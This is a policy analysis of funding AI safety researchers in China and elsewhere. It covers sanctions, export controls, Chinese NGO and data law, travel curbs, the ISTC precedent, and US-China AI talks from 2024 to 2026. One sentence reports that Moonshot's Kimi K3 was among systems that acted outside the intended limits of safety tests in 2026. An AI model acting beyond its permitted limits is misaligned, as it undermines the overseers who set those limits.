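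Whether a grant is legal depends first on who receives it. American academics may have to check potential partners and their institutions against sanctions lists. A grant to a professor at an unlisted university could be allowed when the same grant to a listed institute would not be. Anyone funding researchers in Russia, Iran or North Korea would also have to check whether sanctions covered the whole country or a type of payment, even if the researcher was not on a list.

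McKenzie reported that the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law on computer chips and research, would also bar US government agencies from funding members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from August 2024. That could rule out some of China's best-known scientists. The bar would not by itself stop a private foundation or a foreign government from making the same grant.

Sending technology along with the money could raise separate export-control problems. Researchers may have to consult the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of export-controlled items, which includes some encryption software. Paying someone to read published papers is therefore legally simpler than giving a grant that comes with unpublished code. The funder would need to know whether any method it shared was controlled, and whether publishing it first would change that.

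Computing power could be the hardest thing to provide. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to protect its lead in AI. A foundation that sent such chips to a safety laboratory in Beijing would conflict with that policy, even if the project were harmless. The foundation could ask the researchers to use smaller models or chips they already had, but they might then be unable to study the systems that worried it most.

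Investment rules matter more for joint companies than for grants. American companies that set up joint ventures may face rules on investment leaving or entering the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments that could affect national security. These rules seem unlikely to stop a foundation from paying a professor's salary, because the foundation doesn't buy part of her university. But they would almost certainly apply to Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory if it merged American and Chinese companies.

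The next table applies these rules to the three forms of funding. The entries are inferences from what each rule is meant to control, so a funder would need a lawyer to check them against the rules' current wording.

| Rule | Grant for a researcher in China | Joint institute | Scientist exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | Could block a listed person or employer | Could exclude a partner | Could exclude a visitor or host |
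| Bar on funding "malign" talent programme members | Blocks US agency grants to members | Blocks US agency awards to members | Blocks US agency awards to members |
| Export controls | Matter mainly if technology comes with the money | Likely to affect shared chips and software | Could affect software or data that visitors take home |
| Investment rules | Unlikely to apply | Could apply to a joint company | Unlikely to apply |

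Some of these rules also apply to private funders. After the satellite investigation that led to the Cox Report, the US government charged two American companies, Loral and Hughes, with breaking its arms-export regulations in connection with launching civilian satellites on Chinese rockets. Loral paid $14 million to settle in 2002, and Hughes paid a $32 million fine. An AI foundation whose engineers helped a Chinese laboratory fix its training software might face similar questions, even if the project was about safety.

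Funders outside the United States may have more freedom. A Swiss foundation is not a US agency, so the talent-programme bar does not apply to it. It would still have to follow Swiss law and check whether American rules applied to any US chips or software it passed on. If it sent only money and published its grantees' results, it would probably face fewer American restrictions than a foundation in California. But if it depended on American donors, US law or political pressure could affect what it funded.

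Some American politicians want tighter rules. Washington Free Beacon's *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'* describes a House China committee report on US-funded research involving Chinese universities. The committee objected that Pentagon and intelligence money was giving China "back-door access" to military technology. A complaint about missing legal guardrails implies that much of this funding was lawful, but also that funders can't count on it staying lawful. A five-year grant could become illegal in its second year, after the researcher had left her old job.

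Even if officials agree that cooperation is legal, it may not go ahead. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to the Chinese general in charge of weapons research to propose restarting the laboratory exchanges. The general wanted the letter to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Bush administration officials agreed that it had been legal, but despite several attempts Brooks could not get them to say that the United States had benefited. The original programme never resumed. Throughout those years, China's weapons scientists continued to meet American academics, including John Lewis of Stanford University, whose contacts had survived the Cox Report.

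## Would the host government permit it?

China's government might allow foreign money for safety research if Chinese officials helped to direct it. It would probably refuse a programme that openly aimed to draw people away from capabilities work. Russia accepted foreign funding to redirect its scientists when it could barely pay them, and withdrew after its finances recovered. But China can already afford to pay its AI researchers.

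### Why Russia left the ISTC

Russian officials complained about the ISTC for years before Russia left it. According to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*, they disliked its tax-free status and worried that it exposed Russia to military and commercial espionage. They also came to regard its work as finished, because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had retired or died and funding for science had grown since the 1990s.

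Schweitzer (2012), the centre's first executive director, had expected it to last about ten years. He dates the Russian government's loss of interest to 2006, when its spokesmen began to say that the redirection of weapons scientists was complete. Some officials called the centre a "competitor" to Russia's own programmes.

President Dmitry Medvedev announced on 11 August 2010 that Russia would withdraw from the ISTC agreement, which had always been provisional. For nine months nobody knew what would happen to some 342 projects already under way. Russia then agreed to let approved projects finish, and sent formal notice of withdrawal in July 2011. The Moscow office stopped work after 15 July 2015 and the secretariat moved to Astana in Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

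Nearly five years passed between the announcement and the closure. On that timetable, a researcher in Beijing with a two-year grant could finish her project even if the government changed its mind the day after she started. But if she had left a job at a frontier laboratory to make a career in safety, she would need another grant when that one ended.

Money explains only part of the withdrawal. Schweitzer thinks the decisive factor was probably that nobody in the Russian government wanted responsibility for the centre. The atomic energy ministry had looked after it in the 1990s, but in 2007 the ministry's business passed to Rosatom, a state corporation that sells nuclear power stations abroad. Rosatom was competing with companies from the countries that funded the centre, and had little to gain from coordinating those countries' grants.

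The scientists still wanted the ISTC, and tens of thousands of Russians had received its grants. But WMD Junction argues that scientists had lost the political influence they had under the Soviet Union, while veterans of the security services had gained it. The Russian Academy of Sciences could in theory have taken over Rosatom's role, but it showed little interest and lacked access to the sensitive sites where many grantees worked.

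Having grateful grantees was not enough in Moscow, so an AI funder would need a Chinese ministry or agency that gained something from the programme and would defend it to the security services.

### Does China need the money?

China's government does not need foreign money to pay AI researchers. Its statistics bureau put national spending on research and development at about 3.6 trillion yuan in 2024, or roughly $500 billion. The illustrative programme of 200 half-time researchers would cost $30 million a year, which is 0.006 percent of that. In Russia in 1993, by contrast, a $500 grant was worth a year's salary.

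Some Chinese researchers do need foreign funding. A graduate in Beijing who wants to work on safety full time may find no paid post, as the ChinaTalk essay described. But Chinese officials decide whether a foreign foundation may operate in the country, and they could solve her problem with Chinese money if they thought it important. Otherwise, they have little reason to take a political risk for her.

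A government that doesn't need the money may still consent. China's nuclear weapons scientists joined the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s without receiving any American money, because they wanted the knowledge and the contact. China's government may similarly want AI safety knowledge. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the systems that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests in 2026. Officials worried about another such incident might welcome foreign experts even if they could easily pay for the research themselves.

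That kind of consent gives a funder less influence. In 1994, Russia accepted foreign auditors and let foreigners help decide which projects went ahead, partly because it had few other ways to keep its institutes open. China could decline those terms and lose almost nothing.

### What Chinese law asks of foreign money

A foreign foundation that wants to pay researchers in China is subject to the law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which took effect on 1 January 2017. The law covers foundations and think tanks, and puts the police in charge of registering them. Chinese people and institutions may not accept funding from an overseas organisation that has neither registered an office nor filed notice of a temporary activity.

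| Route | What the foundation needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Registered office | A sponsor from an official list, usually a government department, and then registration with the police | The sponsor has to approve each year's plan of work |
| Temporary activity | A Chinese partner that obtains the approvals and files with the police | Lasts no more than a year before the partner must file again |
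| Academic cooperation | A foreign university or scientific institute working with a Chinese one, under separate state rules | Does not obviously cover a foundation that pays individuals |

The temporary route would suit a workshop better than a researcher's switch from capabilities to safety work. A researcher on a five-year grant would depend on her partner institution to file again every year, and each filing would give officials a chance to stop the project quietly.

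The rule on Chinese partners also favours universities. The partner has to be a state body, a public institution such as a state university, or an officially recognised social organisation, so Tsinghua University could qualify but a private company such as DeepSeek could not. A foundation could still hire a former DeepSeek engineer through Tsinghua, but professors would be much easier to reach, and many of them would not have done capabilities work anyway.

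The academic route may be the most practical. A foundation could give money to a university in Singapore or Switzerland, which would run a joint project with a Chinese university. Whether officials accepted this would probably depend on how much control the foundation kept.

China's anti-espionage law already covered state secrets and intelligence. In July 2023, China widened it to cover other documents, data and materials related to national security or interests. The law does not precisely define which materials qualify. A professor could probably send a foreign funder her published results safely, but she could be in danger if she sent a report on how her former employer trains its models.

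Net diversion is very hard to measure because a funder would have to ask about the staffing and progress of a strategically important company. The ISTC questioned its grantees with the Russian government's agreement. A foundation that questioned its grantees in Beijing without such agreement could put them at risk of prosecution.

China's rules on data exports affect the research itself. The Data Security Law of 2021 and later regulations require a security assessment by the internet regulator before anyone sends "important data" abroad. In March 2024 the regulator exempted data generated through academic cooperation if it contains no important data or personal information. Scores on a publicly available AI safety test would probably qualify. Records of real conversations between Chinese users and a chatbot are useful for studying misuse, but they may well contain personal information and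 could need approval.

### Who may travel

Chinese travel restrictions are a more direct obstacle to exchanges. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. By 2026 this advice had become a system of permissions. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since earlier that year.

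In September officials began extending the limits to some families, so the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval even for short trips. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said they did not know whether every affected employee's family had to comply but expected the government to add more names over time.

China's new rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the rules allow the government to stop people from leaving if it thinks they endanger China's industrial or technological security. China had long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state companies, and in 2026 engineers at private AI companies came under similar controls.

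A funder could hold its meetings in Beijing or Shanghai, or invite doctoral students who are not yet on any list. But a long exchange visit to California now looks nearly impossible for any of the roughly 200 people who can lead large-scale pre-training.

Grants would avoid this problem because the researcher stays in China. Russian institute directors welcomed Western grants, and Chinese officials might likewise welcome a well-paid safety post in Shanghai if it kept someone from leaving for Silicon Valley. They would be less welcoming if the post took someone away from Alibaba.

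### Beijing's stated position

China's leaders present AI safety and resistance to American pressure as parts of one policy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, as quoted in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The complaint about national security refers to Washington's justification for blacklists and chip controls.

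Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, was blunter, warning before the official talks that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Posts from such accounts often indicate what officials are willing to see in public, though the accounts don't set policy.

Beijing prefers to cooperate through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it helped to design. The day after the organization's founding agreement, the Chinese government's main economic planning agency and other departments published a plan for international cooperation on AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A Chinese government summary says the plan covers joint training of digital talent and stronger cooperation on AI security and governance.

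A fund for safety researchers could fit under either of those headings, so an official who wanted to approve one could say that it carried out existing policy. But the plan concentrates on sharing data, computing power and open-source models with other countries, and nothing in it suggests that China wants foreigners to pay Chinese scientists.

China's reaction to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shows how it may treat a proposal that combines AI safety with slowing China down. In the essay, published in September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that this would need China's cooperation, but also that the United States should keep restricting China's access to chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation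 and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

In the same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The two reactions are consistent, since Chinese officials seem willing to discuss common dangers but not as part of a plan to keep China behind.

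### Would Beijing accept a fund it helped to run?

A jointly directed fund would address several of these concerns. China and a group of foreign donors could each contribute half the money, and a board with equal numbers from each side would choose the projects. A Chinese university would employ the researchers in China, and all the researchers would publish their results. The foreign side would have no more access to Chinese laboratories than the Chinese side had to foreign ones.

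China already takes part in unofficial work on similar terms. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to the center's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese officials and American participants, including the Asia Society, met in Beijing in August 2026 with AI collaboration on the agenda. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, the Tsinghua center's deputy director, argues that practical cooperation on safety should go on alongside competition.

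Chinese priorities have also moved closer to those of a foreign safety funder. The Korea Times cites Concordia AI's finding that official concern has shifted from what AI systems may say to what they can do, as agents have become more common. A foreign funder and a Chinese regulator could now agree, for example, on a study of how to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital's computers.

These examples show that Beijing tolerates meetings and joint reports. Paying salaries is a larger step, and a government that shares control of a fund can change what the fund does.

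China could relabel money it was already spending as its contribution to a joint fund. If each side promised $20 million a year and China counted $15 million of existing university grants towards its share, the fund would appear to provide $40 million a year but add only $25 million. The foreign donors could ask for proof that the Chinese money was new, but they would have to take much of the answer on trust.

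The Chinese side could also decide who was eligible. Russia certified which ISTC applicants were weapons scientists, and it had reasons to be generous. China would have reason to be strict if the applicants came from its best AI companies. If officials rejected enough company staff that the share of funded time taken from capabilities work fell from 30 to 10 percent, the illustrative programme's net diversion would fall from 6 researcher-years to 2.

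The programme would then be easier to approve but less likely to slow capabilities work. A funder who wants more safety research could accept that, because the professors and graduates who remained eligible might still do work that nobody else would pay for. But the vetting would remove most of the benefit for a funder who wants to slow China down.

### Why it would refuse redirection

Beijing's treatment of AI staff since early 2026 suggests that it regards them as strategic assets. It has restricted their travel. When the American company Meta bought the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion, the government ordered Meta to undo the purchase and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. The Business Times says the travel limits are not necessarily linked to Manus, but both measures aim to stop technology and expertise from leaking abroad.

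Redirection would keep researchers in the country but take them off the work the government wants them to do. If a foreign foundation offered 10 million yuan a year each to ten of the people who lead pre-training at Chinese companies, officials would hardly need to read the research plan to see what the companies stood to lose. The senior version of the programme appeals to a funder who wants to slow a rival because it takes away people the rival's companies rely on, and that also makes its effect easy for the rival to recognise.

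A foundation could keep quiet about wanting to slow China and describe the programme purely as safety research, but that would be risky for the grantees. Proposals of this kind are public, and Chinese security officials could ask why an organisation that claimed to care about safety preferred applicants from frontier laboratories. If they concluded that the programme was economic sabotage, they could punish the Chinese researchers who took the money more easily than a foreign foundation.

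Statements by Americans who favour contact can add to the suspicion. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for AI talks because they show Washington where China is going. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to give up the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but a Chinese security official could quote her to argue against every programme that brings foreigners into Chinese laboratories.

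Some Chinese commentators already doubt American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators claimed Washington asked for AI talks only because it feared losing its lead. They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever the talks produced.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Permission for a joint fund would most likely come from the US and Chinese governments, since few Chinese universities would want to be the first to test the rules alone. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They approached the earlier talks differently, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a matter of security and risk. China appeared to treat the dialogue more as a way to stabilise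 the whole relationship, much as it had once used talks on climate change.

No further official round took place for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

According to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators had mainly taken over the AI agenda for the new talks. They already met often, so they could keep the talks going. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, and the analysis predicted that AI talks would lean towards subjects such as export controls. A research fund set up through these talks could be the first thing either side suspended in a trade dispute.

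A dispute over distillation nearly got in the way. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but a rival can also do it without permission by sending a model very large numbers of questions and training on the replies. According to The Straits Times, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, on 8 September accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless".

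The accusation matters for funding whether or not it is correct. The companies it names employ many of the people a redirection programme would want to recruit. An American foundation would struggle to defend a joint project with any of them, and the companies would have reason to wonder whether foreign safety researchers had come to collect evidence. Some ordinary safety work could also look suspicious, since testing a model for dangerous answers involves sending it thousands of questions and keeping the replies.

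The talks continued despite the accusation. Twelve days after it, on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and said that the dialogue was now in place. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva talks came earlier. Xi then went to Washington for a summit with Trump. According to China's account, he told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

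At the summit, the US and China agreed to another exchange by November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical, and mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but not research.

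The incident channel still needed rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. He thought the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. In China, those could include members of CnAISDA.

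Such staff would need to understand how AI agents fail, so the channel could create modest official demand for safety researchers on both sides. It might also be the easiest place to begin joint work, because both governments have already accepted its purpose. It would employ a few dozen people at most, and probably nobody who trains leading models.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, before the next meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest the governments' discussions had come to joint technical work.

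Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

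On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in the same week he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

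Neither government appears to have announced joint research or money for researchers. Guardrails could eventually include a research programme, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but their trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January. According to VOA, even before Shenzhen, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

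The talks are more useful to a foundation as a guide to what Beijing will agree to than as a source of formal approval. Between May and November, Beijing agreed to discuss risks, report incidents and keep humans in control, but not to let foreigners inspect laboratories or influence what Chinese researchers work on. A proposal to fund studies of AI incidents would be close to what it agreed to, while a proposal to recruit from DeepSeek would fall outside it.

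### Russia, Iran and North Korea today

Funding researchers would now be harder in Russia than in China. A 2015 law lets Russian prosecutors declare a foreign organisation "undesirable", which makes it illegal to take part in the organisation's work. The government has applied the label to the University of California, Berkeley, and to RASA, an association of Russian-speaking scientists abroad, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Russia's Scientists Were an Asset to the Kremlin. Then They Became 'Undesirable.'* Anyone involved with RASA may face criminal proceedings.

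RASA was once welcome in Russia, where it opened centres in St Petersburg, Tomsk and Kazan, and some of its members met Vladimir Putin to argue for fairer research grants. It stopped working there in 2019 and supported Ukrainian scientists after the full-scale invasion. If a researcher in Moscow took a foreign AI safety grant today, the government could declare her funder "undesirable" halfway through the project, and she would then have to give up the grant or risk her safety.

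Government permission matters little in Iran and North Korea because neither country is known to train models near the frontier. A foreign funder would find little capabilities work to draw people away from and few specialists to recruit. Sanctions would block most payments, and both governments treat unapproved contact with Western organisations as a security matter. In the 1990s, people feared that Soviet scientists would take their knowledge to these countries. Today an AI company's finished model can be sent there as a file, and grants to local researchers would not prevent that.
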